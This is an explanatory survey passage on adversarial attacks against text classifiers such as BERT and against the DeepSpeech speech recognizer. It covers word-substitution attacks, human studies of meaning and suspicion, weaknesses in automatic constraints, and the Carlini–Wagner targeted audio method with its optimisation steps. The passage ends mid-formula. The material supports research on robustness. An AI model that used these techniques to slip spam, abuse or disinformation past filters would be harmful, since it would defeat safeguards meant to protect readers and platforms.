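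### Almost any word can flip something

In the exact count, 95% of vocabulary words can each flip at least 6.5% of AG News articles and 12.4% of MR reviews. The top 0.1%, about 20 words, flip as many as 38.7% and 49.4%. The 38.7% figure can't be the maximum for a single word on AG News, because "Linux" alone has a $\kappa$ of 49% there.

The ten strongest words on MR are mostly negative, such as "never". MR has as many positive reviews as negative ones, so a word that only pushes labels toward "negative" can flip at most about half of the reviews. A $\kappa$ near 50% therefore means such a word can flip almost every positive review.

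Chandler's (2025) MIT News article, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, instead reports that 0.1% of the words account for almost half of all reversals in some applications. This cannot be true given the exact values of $\rho$ if "reversals" means all the flips in the count. On MR, 16.2% of all sentence-word pairs flip, and the top 0.1% of words appear in only 0.1% of the pairs. Even if each of these words flipped every review, they would account for only 0.6% of the flips. The vulnerability is spread over thousands of words, although a few are much stronger than the rest.

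All of these sentences came from the training set. On MR reviews outside the training set, the estimated $\rho$ was only 77.2%, so those reviews were easier to flip.

### SP-Attack

Xu and colleagues turned the ranking into an attack called SP-Attack, which always changes exactly one word. It takes the 50 words with the highest estimated $\kappa$ and puts each of them in every position of the sentence, which makes 1,000 versions of a 20-word review. It then submits versions drawn from this pool until it has found 50 that flip the label or has tried them all. Of those that flip it, the attack returns the one with the highest score:

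$$3\cos(H(x'),H(x))-20\,\frac{\text{PPL}(x')}{\text{PPL}(x)}.$$

Here $H$ is a sentence embedding, and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. The weights make this mostly a score for fluency. A drop in similarity from 1 to 0.8 lowers the score by 0.6 points, as does a 3% rise in perplexity relative to the original. Meaning affects the comparison mainly through the minimum similarity of 0.8, which applied to all the attacks.

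The table gives the share of correctly classified texts that each attack flipped on BERT.

| Attack | Source of the new words | MR, any number of changes | MR, one word | AG News, any number of changes | AG News, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | 72.4% | 35.6% | 65.2% | 11.1% |
| BAE | BERT's suggestions | 41.3% | 27.5% | 19.3% | 6.9% |
| CLARE | RoBERTa's suggestions | 90.0% | 59.6% | 84.4% | 32.6% |
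| SP-Attack | 50 words with high κ | – | 93.5% | – | 82.7% |

SP-Attack did better on MR by changing one word than any of the other attacks did by changing several, and it came close to CLARE on AG News. But against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it flipped 73.2% of MR reviews, while CLARE flipped 89.8%.

The attack needs only the victim classifier's labels, but estimating $\kappa$ requires white-box access. The estimation took 12,242 queries per sentence on MR, though an attacker has to do this only once per classifier. Each attack then took 470 queries, fewer than CLARE's 1,460 but more than the 166 in TextFooler's original tests. The same gradients can produce training examples for a defense, SP-Defense.

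For the human ratings, Xu and colleagues chose 100 texts per collection that TextFooler, CLARE and SP-Attack had all flipped. Two people rated each output from 1 to 5 for similarity to the original and for fluency, and said whether it still had the original label.

| Collection | Attack | Similarity | Fluency | Original label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | TextFooler | 3.93 | 3.47 | 69% |
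| MR | CLARE | 3.96 | 3.41 | 83% |
| MR | SP-Attack | 4.02 | 3.48 | 93% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 3.40 | 3.41 | 80% |
| AG News | CLARE | 3.37 | 3.33 | 82% |
| AG News | SP-Attack | 3.47 | 3.39 | 87% |

The differences in similarity and fluency are too small to mean much, since two raters of the same MR review gave the same fluency score only 27.7% of the time. Raters agreed on the label 79.0% of the time, and SP-Attack has a clear lead on that measure. Changing one word leaves more of the review intact than changing three.

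Still, 93% is probably too high for SP-Attack's successes as a whole, because the sample excludes reviews that only SP-Attack can flip. Those reviews may need a harsher word. A review that three different attacks can flip is likely to be close to the decision boundary, where a mild change is enough.

### How many of these flips involve synonyms?

SP-Attack uses the same 50 words whatever word it replaces, so it finds a synonym only by accident. The similarity floor doesn't change this, because one word has limited influence on the embedding of a whole sentence. BAE also has a floor of 0.8, yet in an example from *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), it changed "bad" to "great" in a review that said a film "resembles a bad high school production of grease".

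TextFooler's one-word rate of 35.6% on MR is more relevant, since its candidates come from counter-fitted embeddings, but few of those candidates are strict synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of words that TextFooler had changed in AG News articles. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms in the sense the article used. Another 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense, and 1.55 were different forms of the same word. WordNet doesn't list every fair substitute, so the synonym counts are somewhat low, but about 27 of the 30 neighbours fit none of these categories.

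If only dictionary synonyms are allowed, there are few enough single-word swaps for a computer to try them all. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did so for a small convolutional network on SST in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. They took synonyms from a paraphrase database and kept those with a matching part of speech, which left at most 49 possible single swaps per sentence.

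When Huang and colleagues allowed up to three synonym swaps per sentence, the network's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 69.8%, meaning that 17.7% of the correctly classified sentences could be flipped. The rate for a single swap can't be higher, but such flips do exist. Changing "hollywood too rarely provides" to "hollywood too rarely gives" turned a positive label negative, and that substitution is hard to object to. Others are more doubtful, such as replacing "fails loudly" with "fails aloud".

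Less thorough searches found lower rates, such as HotFlip's 2% on SST with up to two swaps. *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) applied fixed replacement rules to Amazon reviews. Changing one word per review lowered DistilBERT's accuracy from 93% to 92% and an LSTM's from 89.1% to 86.1%. Two changes lowered them to 90.4% and 85.2%. An attacker who searched for the most damaging synonym in each review would lower accuracy more than fixed rules do.

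These experiments used different models and synonym lists, and none tried every genuine synonym against BERT. Together, they suggest that replacing one word with a true synonym changes the label of somewhere between 1% and 18% of reviews. The 93.5% rate is for an attacker who can insert almost any word. However, *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proves that for some texts and networks, no single-word substitution, synonym or not, can change the label.

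Even if no single synonym swap changes the label of a review, one may change the label of a slightly edited version. Zhang and colleagues looked for such versions by choosing a pair of counter-fitted synonyms and then editing other words in the sentence until swapping the pair flipped the label. The edited sentence has to sound natural, but it may differ in meaning from the original, because only the swap is supposed to preserve meaning. For instance, after they changed "grease" to "musicals" in the review of the "bad high school production", swapping "bad" and "unhealthy" flipped the label.

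With at most two edits, the search found a vulnerable relative for 94.3% of SST-2 sentences on BERT. Allowing up to six raised this to 98.7%, and successful searches needed 1.4 edits on average. However, "unhealthy" is a poor synonym for "bad" here, and human raters noticed such problems. In a sample of sentences from the six-edit search, raters gave the same sentiment before and after the swap 71% of the time, compared with 85% for the unedited originals. If 71% held for all the sentences found on BERT, about 70% of SST-2 sentences would have a relative whose label one harmless swap can flip.

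## Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

The answer depends heavily on what researchers ask people to judge. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) estimates that only about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning of the text. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports that people gave TextFooler's altered reviews the correct sentiment label 86% of the time. These findings are compatible because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly positive or negative.

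### The automatic constraints

The simplest of the constraints that stand in for human judgment is a minimum cosine similarity between the old word and the new one in counter-fitted embeddings. Some attacks set a maximum distance instead. For vectors of length 1 the two rules are equivalent, because

$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2-2\cos(u,v).$$

The genetic attack's limit of 0.5 on the squared distance, for example, is the same as a minimum cosine of 0.75.

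Another constraint sets a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered text, as computed by a sentence encoder, usually Google's Universal Sentence Encoder. Many attacks encode only the changed word and the seven words on either side, which makes the check stricter than comparing whole reviews.

The remaining constraints concern grammar, fluency and the amount of change:

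- A part-of-speech check can be strict or loose. TextFooler's version lets nouns and verbs replace each other.
- A grammar checker counts errors before and after the change. The usual choice is LanguageTool, a free proofreading program with thousands of hand-written rules.
- A fluency score comes from a language model. Perplexity is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$ for a text of $n$ words, so a model that gives every word a probability of 1/50 assigns the text a perplexity of 50.
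- A cap limits the share of words the attack may change.

The table shows the main settings listed by Chiang and Lee and by Hauser and colleagues. Most come from the TextAttack library and can differ from those in the original papers. For instance, TextFooler's minimum word similarity is 0.7 in its paper and 0.5 in the library. TFAdjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler.

| Attack | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Other constraints |
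|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 0.75 | – | language model score |
| PWWS | – | – | – |
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878, 15-word window | part of speech |
| BERT-Attack | – | 0.2, whole text | at most 40% of words changed |
| BAE | – | 0.936, 15-word window | part of speech |
| CLARE | – | 0.7, 15-word window | probability above 0.005 in the gap |
| TFAdjusted | 0.9 | 0.98, 15-word window | part of speech, no new grammar errors |

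The effect of a similarity threshold also depends on which two texts the encoder compares. Hauser and colleagues found that their copy of TextFooler compared each new version with the previous version, not with the original, so small changes could add up. A cosine of 0.878 is an angle of about 29 degrees, so three such steps in the same direction would turn the vector by 86 degrees and leave a similarity of 0.07. When Hauser and colleagues changed the program to compare with the original, its attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Chiang and Lee later listed TextFooler as comparing with the original and BAE as comparing with the previous version.

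### Meaning, label and suspicion

Papers on these attacks often fail to distinguish between three standards for altered text. The first is that the altered text must mean the same as the original. TextFooler failed this standard when it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The definition of an adversarial example requires only that a person would still give the altered text the same label. For sentiment, this is usually easier than preserving the meaning. Changing "the plot is gripping" to "the soundtrack is gripping" alters the meaning but leaves the opinion positive. In other tasks, a change can preserve the meaning but alter the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct answer.

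The third standard is that a reader doesn't suspect tampering. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which still sounds like praise, but few reviewers would write it.

The wording of a survey can lead people to confuse these standards. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs, and recommend asking whether the change preserves the meaning. When Hauser and colleagues asked this in a first trial, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The researchers then added a note to explain the difference.

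### Stricter thresholds

Morris and colleagues showed ten crowd workers each of 100 successful attacks for every combination of attack and review collection. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's.

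They then used human ratings to choose similarity thresholds. Ratings of word pairs led them to a minimum word similarity of 0.9. With that minimum in place, they generated reviews at five levels of sentence similarity from 0.95 to 0.99, and people agreed on average that the meaning survived at 0.98. The sentence scores come from an encoder based on BERT, so the 0.98 isn't directly comparable to TextFooler's 0.878. They added both thresholds and LanguageTool to TextFooler's search to make TFAdjusted.

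| Reviews | Meaning rating, TextFooler → TFAdjusted | Attack success rate, TextFooler → TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|
| MR | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |

TFAdjusted's altered reviews were also harder to spot than TextFooler's. Workers shown a mix of original and altered MR reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TFAdjusted, where guessing would give 50%.

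The threshold on words reduced the attack's success rate the most. Removing it raised TFAdjusted's success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7% and removing the grammar check only to 11.6%. With the same strict constraints, a more thorough genetic search raised the rate only to 12.0%, and it used about 4,400 queries per review, compared with 27 for the greedy search.

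Morris and colleagues also printed ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. TextFooler flipped nine of the ten labels and TFAdjusted flipped one. Some of TextFooler's nine successful rewrites clearly reverse the opinion, such as the one that changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals". But TFAdjusted also failed on a review in which TextFooler only changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which seems a fair substitution. The strict thresholds evidently reject some valid adversarial examples too.

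Hauser and colleagues make the same objection, because their own raters accepted some substitutions well below 0.9. They tried intermediate settings, always measuring similarity to the original text. With a minimum similarity of 0.7 for words and 0.90 for sentences, TextFooler flipped BERT's label on 11.6% of AG News articles and 25.2% of Yelp reviews. Raising the word threshold to 0.8 reduced these rates to 7.5% and 11.1%. BERT looks much more robust under any of these settings than under the original ones, although the exact rate depends on the thresholds chosen.

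### Why bad substitutions get through

Chiang and Lee examined where the bad substitutions come from. In the review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet lists only "commend" as a synonym for that sense. "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, and WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate" for that sense. PWWS combines the lists for all senses, so it may try "I highly urge it".

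Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news articles from AG News that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT classifier. Of the 26,600 words PWWS substituted, 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense the article used, 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense, and 3.8% were different forms of the same word. An appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the first two groups, with the same attack and type of model. These percentages depend on a program that guesses the sense of each word. Such programs make mistakes, but its error rate would have to be very high for most of the substitutions to be correct.

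BERT's candidate lists contain even fewer synonyms than the lists of counter-fitted neighbours. On average, only 0.22 of 30 counter-fitted neighbours were synonyms in the right sense. Among BERT's 30 most probable words, the average was 0.08 with the original word masked and 0.14 with it visible. Preserving meaning therefore depends almost entirely on the constraints.

Chiang and Lee tested whether word similarity can separate synonyms in the right sense from other words, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Similarity scored 0.980 against antonyms, which counter-fitting pushes away from the original word, and at least 0.900 against random words. It scored only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense, because an embedding gives each word the same vector whichever sense a sentence uses. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, worse than chance, because those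 forms are often closer to the original than its synonyms are. Raising the similarity threshold can therefore remove good synonyms while still allowing "recommends" to replace "recommend".

Sentence encoders were no better at detecting changes in meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per article, using one kind of replacement at a time, such as synonyms, antonyms or random common words. Even with random common words, similarity to the original mostly stayed above 0.80, which would easily pass the thresholds for BERT-Attack and CLARE. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. The original and altered texts still share most of their words, and most encoders aren't trained to tell such texts apart. Two encoders trained on sentence similarity were better at separating antonyms from synonyms, but one of them still couldn't reliably distinguish synonyms for a word's intended sense from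 synonyms for its other senses.

Chiang and Lee tested the grammar checker LanguageTool on 1,039 news texts in which it had found no errors. They put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, but LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per text. It missed the error in "Storage, servers bruises HP earnings update", for instance. These misses matter for TFAdjusted, whose results supposedly contain no new grammatical errors. When TFAdjusted attacked BERT on AG News, 43% of its substitutions were other forms of the original word, as when it changed "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

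A constraint that works on ordinary text can fail during an attack because the attack keeps the most damaging candidate that passes. Against a sentiment classifier, that is likely to be a word that actually changes the sentiment. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the constraints themselves, swapping words for their antonyms and searching for versions whose sentence embeddings stay as close as possible to the original's.

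Chiang and Lee found similar results for TextFooler on sentiment data and on AG News, which contains news topics rather than opinions. Right-sense synonyms made up 0.8% of its substitutions on AG News, 0.9% on SST-2 and 1.4% on IMDB. They report no such comparison for PWWS.

A more serious objection is that synonymy is a much stricter test than whether a sentence keeps its label. About 90% of TextFooler's substitutions on SST-2 were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word, but Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge them. Their examples are often dreadful, such as a headline in which "Second Private Team" became "Second Privy Remit". But a review can contain several such substitutions and still make it clear whether the reviewer liked the film.

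### From single words to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues asked people about individual substitutions. They used four attacks on BERT classifiers for AG News and Yelp, and took 100 substitutions from each attack. Five workers saw each substitution in an 11-word extract and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it preserved the meaning. The researchers accepted a substitution if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

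| Attack | Average rating | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE came last although it had the highest minimum sentence similarity of the four. When workers saw the two words without the extract, PWWS scored 3.83, almost the same as TextFooler's 3.88. PWWS's drop to 2.70 in context fits Chiang and Lee's finding that it often picks a synonym for the wrong sense of a word.

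The claim that 96% to 99% of attacks are invalid comes from a calculation based on these ratings. Let $q$ be the share of substitutions that people accept, and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words. If an attack is valid only when every substitution is acceptable, and the substitutions are independent, the share of valid attacks is

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

With $q=0.24$, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two, and 1.4% if it changes three. Summed over the number of words changed, the chance is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack, and about 1% for BAE.

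The result depends strongly on text length, because longer texts usually need more changes. When TextFooler attacked the training data, only 11% of its AG News outputs and 26% of its Yelp outputs differed from the original by one or two words. On MR's short reviews, about half of TextFooler's successful attacks in Xu and colleagues' tests changed a single word. If 24% of those substitutions were acceptable, at least 12% of the successful attacks would be valid, three times the estimate for the longer texts.

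Independence between substitutions is also doubtful. If a quarter of the texts received only good substitutions and the rest only bad ones, a quarter of the attacks would be valid, however many words each one changed. Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is more likely too high, since people probably become less willing to accept a text as the changes accumulate. They didn't ask anyone to rate complete texts, so neither argument establishes whether the estimate is too high or too low.

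### What readers notice

Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people about complete texts from IMDB, MR and Yelp, each with at most 50 words. Nine attacks had altered the texts to fool DistilBERT classifiers. Participants first saw five altered and five original texts in random order. They labeled each text's sentiment, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw altered texts next to the originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the altered texts kept the original meaning.

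The table shows six of the nine attacks. The genetic attack here is a faster version of the original.

| Texts | Correct sentiment label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| Genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
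| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Readers' labels were not significantly less accurate for texts altered by TextFooler and the genetic attack than for the originals. Most of these altered texts therefore count as adversarial examples by the definition, even though readers found them odd and thought they had lost some meaning. People suspected BAE's texts less often than TextFooler's, but they labeled BAE's correctly only slightly more than half the time. BAE's fluent substitutes often reverse the opinion.

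The ranking of the attacks is uncertain, however. In tests by Xu and colleagues, raters confirmed the original label more often for CLARE than for TextFooler. Those tests required high sentence similarity and included only texts that several attacks had flipped. Dyrmishi and colleagues balanced their sample across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, so it may contain a larger share of heavily altered texts than an attack usually produces. They found that changing more words made readers more suspicious but didn't affect their sentiment labels.

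When participants knew how many words the attack had replaced, they identified 52% of the replacements, perhaps partly because the new words were rare. Hauser and colleagues found that the typical word TextFooler removed from Yelp reviews occurred 4,240 times in the training data, while its typical replacement occurred 19 times. Participants suspected 87% of the altered texts they rated least clear, but only 26% of those they rated clearest. The survey also gives further reason to doubt automatic grammar checks, since people said that 41% of the altered texts introduced grammatical errors, while LanguageTool found errors in only 18%.

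A more recent survey found much less suspicion. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, collected 3,715 ratings of MR reviews on a scale from 1, certainly human, to 5, certainly altered. Original reviews averaged 2.05, compared with 2.23 for the genetic attack and 2.24 for TextFooler. These differences were not statistically significant. BAE's reviews averaged 2.68, more than the 2.55 for an attack that inserts typing errors. Of TextFooler's reviews, 21% scored 4 or 5, compared with 17% of the originals.

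Tonni and colleagues don't know why their ranking of BAE and TextFooler differs from the earlier one. The questionnaires differed in ways that could also affect overall suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about grammar and clarity first, which may have made people more suspicious. In the later survey, four of every five sentences were altered, so odd wording may have come to seem normal. Telling a smaller group that most sentences were altered raised the average score only from 2.35 to 2.60. People also disagreed a lot. Of the 315 sentences with three ratings, only 43 got the same score all three times.

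### Language models as judges

The usual automatic measures of similarity between the original and altered text barely predict whether readers will be suspicious. Tonni and colleagues compared eleven of these measures with human suspicion scores and found correlations ranging from −0.14 to 0.02.

They also gave GPT-4 three worked examples and asked it to score the sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 was better at detecting altered text than at predicting how suspicious people would find it. Its scores were still useful when combined with other information. A predictor that used BERT and 322 numerical features, including GPT-4's score, reached a correlation of 0.52 with the human ratings.

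Tonni and colleagues added this predictor to TextFooler as another constraint. For 23 reviews that had looked particularly suspicious, they asked five people whether the version made with or without the new constraint seemed more human. The majority chose the constrained version in 18 cases. The sample is small, and GPT-4 is an old model by 2026 standards, but the experiment shows that an attack can optimize for what readers notice as well as for similarity. It doesn't test whether the new versions keep their sentiment.

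### Does an attacker need to be subtle?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research should start from what real attackers want. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter needs readers to understand the insult, but may not care whether they notice strange spelling or wording. Chen and colleagues therefore assembled Advbench, a collection of datasets for security tasks, and proposed an attack based on simple rules.

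*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) questions synonym attacks for a different reason. To choose effective substitutes, a spammer would need to know the training data or the model's inner workings, or have unlimited access to its predictions. Deliberate misspellings need none of this, so they are a more plausible threat on social media.

Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that fake news and phishing emails must persuade people after passing the filter. Awkward vocabulary can make readers suspicious. The right standard therefore depends on the attack. A forged product review has to look genuine and keep its opinion, while an abusive message only has to remain abusive. Morris and colleagues add the case of an illegally shared document, whose readers know that someone altered it and don't mind as long as the content is intact. A developer testing a sentiment classifier for mistakes needs the altered sentences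 to keep their correct labels, but they need to avoid suspicion only if the test should resemble ordinary reviews.

Newer attacks can use a language model to write the altered text instead of replacing words one at a time, but they are still evaluated with the old measures. *Q-FAKER* (2025) generates texts without querying the victim model and tests them on four Advbench tasks: disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information. It measures quality by similarity under the Universal Sentence Encoder, perplexity and the number of added grammatical errors. None of these measures can show that a toxic message is still toxic, which is what such an attacker most needs to preserve.

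## How is noise computed that makes a recognizer write a chosen sentence?

To flip a sentiment label, an attacker only has to cross one decision boundary. To make a recognizer write a chosen sentence, the attacker has to get every letter right, and in 2017 that looked very hard. Cisse and colleagues tried it with Houdini, the smooth substitute for word error rate that they had built for untargeted attacks. Let $t$ be the text the attacker wants, $\hat{t}$ the recognizer's current transcript, and $g$ the score the recognizer gives to a text. The Houdini loss is

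$$\Pr\left[g(t)-g(\hat{t})<\gamma\right]\times\text{word error rate}(\hat{t},t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The probability is near 1 while the target scores far below the current transcript, and it falls to one half as the target catches up. The word error rate reaches zero when the transcript equals the target. The attacker repeatedly changes the audio a little in the direction that lowers the product.

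Cisse and colleagues got only approximate results, even when the target sounded like the original. They altered a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" to produce "a green thank saint frenzier", but the recognizer wrote "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded different, the transcripts were wrong but not close to the target. They concluded that targeted attacks were "much more challenging" on speech recognizers than on the image systems they had also tested.

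The formula may be part of the cause, because its gradient contains the factor $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 1 gives a factor of 0.61, but a gap of 5 gives 0.000004, so a target that is far behind produces almost no gradient. This can't be the whole explanation, because an attacker can scale the gradient up as long as its direction is accurate.

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner published an attack that computed a gradient through the spectral features and could make DeepSpeech write any sentence they chose. In the same month, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava wrote in *Did you hear that?* that there was no efficient way to compute such a gradient.

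### How DeepSpeech scores a text

A two-second recording has 100 frames, and the training data doesn't show which frames belong to which letter. DeepSpeech handles this with CTC, the method introduced in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006). CTC considers every alignment, meaning every way to assign one symbol to each frame. The decoder turns an alignment into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains that the blank makes double letters possible. Without a blank between the two l's, "hello" would become "helo".

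If $p_i(s)$ is the probability of symbol $s$ in frame $i$, the probability of an alignment $\pi$ is the product of its symbols' probabilities. The probability of a text is the sum over all alignments that produce it:

$$\Pr(t\mid x)=\sum_{\pi\to t}\ \prod_i p_i(\pi_i).$$

The CTC loss is $-\ln\Pr(t\mid x)$. It is zero when the recognizer assigns the text $t$ a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

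Suppose, in an invented example, that someone says "go" in a recording with three frames and an attacker wants the transcript "no". The recognizer gives these probabilities:

| Frame | g | n | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Five alignments produce each word. A dash stands for the blank.

| Alignment for "go" | Probability | Alignment for "no" | Probability |
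|---|---|---|---|
| g g o | 0.096 | n n o | 0.024 |
| g o o | 0.240 | n o o | 0.120 |
| – g o | 0.016 | – n o | 0.008 |
| g – o | 0.096 | n – o | 0.048 |
| g o – | 0.060 | n o – | 0.030 |
| **Total** | **0.508** | **Total** | **0.230** |

The recognizer writes "go", and the CTC loss for "no" is $-\ln 0.230=1.47$. Raising the probability of "n" by 0.01 in frame 1 adds 0.0074 to the total for "no", while the same increase in frame 2 adds only 0.0032, so the attacker gains more by changing frame 1. Suppose the attacker finds noise that moves 0.25 of the probability in frame 1 from "g" to "n". The total for "no" rises to 0.415 and the total for "go" falls to 0.303, so the transcript changes to "no", and the loss for "no" falls to 0.88.

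Real recordings have too many alignments to list. With 100 frames and a text of 50 letters, where no letter appears twice in a row, there are about $10^{40}$. Graves and colleagues avoid listing them by merging alignments that have reached the same point in the text at the same frame, so the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of frames times the length of the text. The calculation uses only additions and multiplications, so it has a gradient. Graves and colleagues needed that gradient to train a network, and an attacker can use it to change the recording.

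### The Carlini and Wagner attack

The attacker wants the quietest perturbation $\delta$ that produces the target. With $C$ for the recognizer's transcript, the problem is

$$\text{minimize}\ \ \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)=t.$$

The altered samples must also stay within the range that a 16-bit audio file can store. The condition on the transcript is either true or false, so it doesn't tell the attacker which small change would bring the target closer. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a penalty:

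$$\text{minimize}\ \ \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)+c\cdot\text{CTC loss}(x+\delta,\,t).$$

The constant $c$ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the noise quiet. A loss of zero guarantees the right transcript, but the transcript can be right long before the loss reaches zero, as it was at 0.88 in the invented example. For one of Carlini and Wagner's recordings, the loss had to fall below 10, which corresponds to a target probability of about 1 in 22,000. The penalty still favors a lower loss after the transcript is right, so the noise may be louder than necessary.

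The loudness term causes trouble too. It depends only on the largest sample of the perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner found that minimizing a maximum tends to make the search swing back and forth around a solution. They minimize the total energy of the noise instead and turn the peak level into a limit $\tau$:

$$\text{minimize}\ \ \sum_i\delta_i^2+c\cdot\text{CTC loss}(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau.$$

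The program then works as follows:

1. Begin with a generous limit $\tau$.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression with respect to every sample of the recording.
3. Move the samples a small step in the direction that lowers the expression, and cut back any change that exceeds the limit.
4. Repeat until the recognizer writes the target exactly.
5. Lower $\tau$ and continue from the current perturbation, until the search can't find a solution any more.

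Step 2 runs backward through the entire recognizer. The CTC calculation gives the effect of each frame's probabilities on the loss, the network gives the effect of the spectral features on those probabilities, and the feature calculation gives the effect of each sample on the features. By the chain rule, multiplying these effects together gives the effect of each sample on the loss. The feature calculation can be included because each of its steps, such as the Fourier transform and the logarithm, has a derivative.

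Carlini and Wagner use the Adam optimizer to change all the audio samples at once, over at most 5,000 steps. It is set to move each sample by roughly 10 units per step, on a scale that runs to 32,768. They need many steps because a single large one along the gradient doesn't make the recognizer write the chosen sentence.

### Results on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers reading sentences aloud. They chose 10 random wrong transcripts for each recording, and their noise made the recognizer write all 1,000 exactly. The noise averaged −31 dB relative to the speech, with a 95% interval from −15 dB (18% of the speech's peak amplitude) to −45 dB (0.6%). Whether a listener can hear the noise depends on more than its peak level.

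Longer target sentences need louder noise, by about 0.1 dB for each extra character. Longer recordings are easier to attack, and the two effects roughly cancel. One example took about an hour on a graphics card of the time, but the card could process ten at once, which reduced the average to a few minutes per example.

This result was for one recognizer, DeepSpeech, under ideal conditions, with the altered file fed directly into it. Adding faint random noise to the file was enough to break the basic version of the attack.

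Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, repeated the attack on a later version of DeepSpeech in English and German, with 40 recordings per test in each language. The attack produced every target sentence when the target was about as long as the original, half as long, or the original with only a negation added. When the target was 50% longer, the attack failed on one of the 40 recordings in each language. The German recognizer was usually easier to fool and needed quieter noise. But the language itself may not be the reason, because the German recognizer was trained on 162 hours of speech, compared with 1,000 for the English one, and made almost twice as many errors on clean recordings.

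### A loss that leaves correct letters alone

Lowering the CTC loss makes every part of the transcript more like the target, even the parts that are already right. If DeepSpeech writes "ABCX" and the attacker wants "ABCD", some of the noise goes into strengthening the A. Carlini and Wagner's improved version first runs the basic attack and records the most probable symbol in each frame of the result. This gives a fixed alignment $\pi$. Starting from the noise it has already found, the program then minimizes a loss that looks at each frame separately:

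$$\ell_i=\max\left(\max_{s\neq\pi_i}y_i(s)-y_i(\pi_i),\ 0\right),$$

where $y_i(s)$ is the recognizer's output for symbol $s$ in frame $i$. The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its description fits this version. The loss is zero as soon as the desired symbol leads in its frame, so the program stops spending noise there. The full problem is

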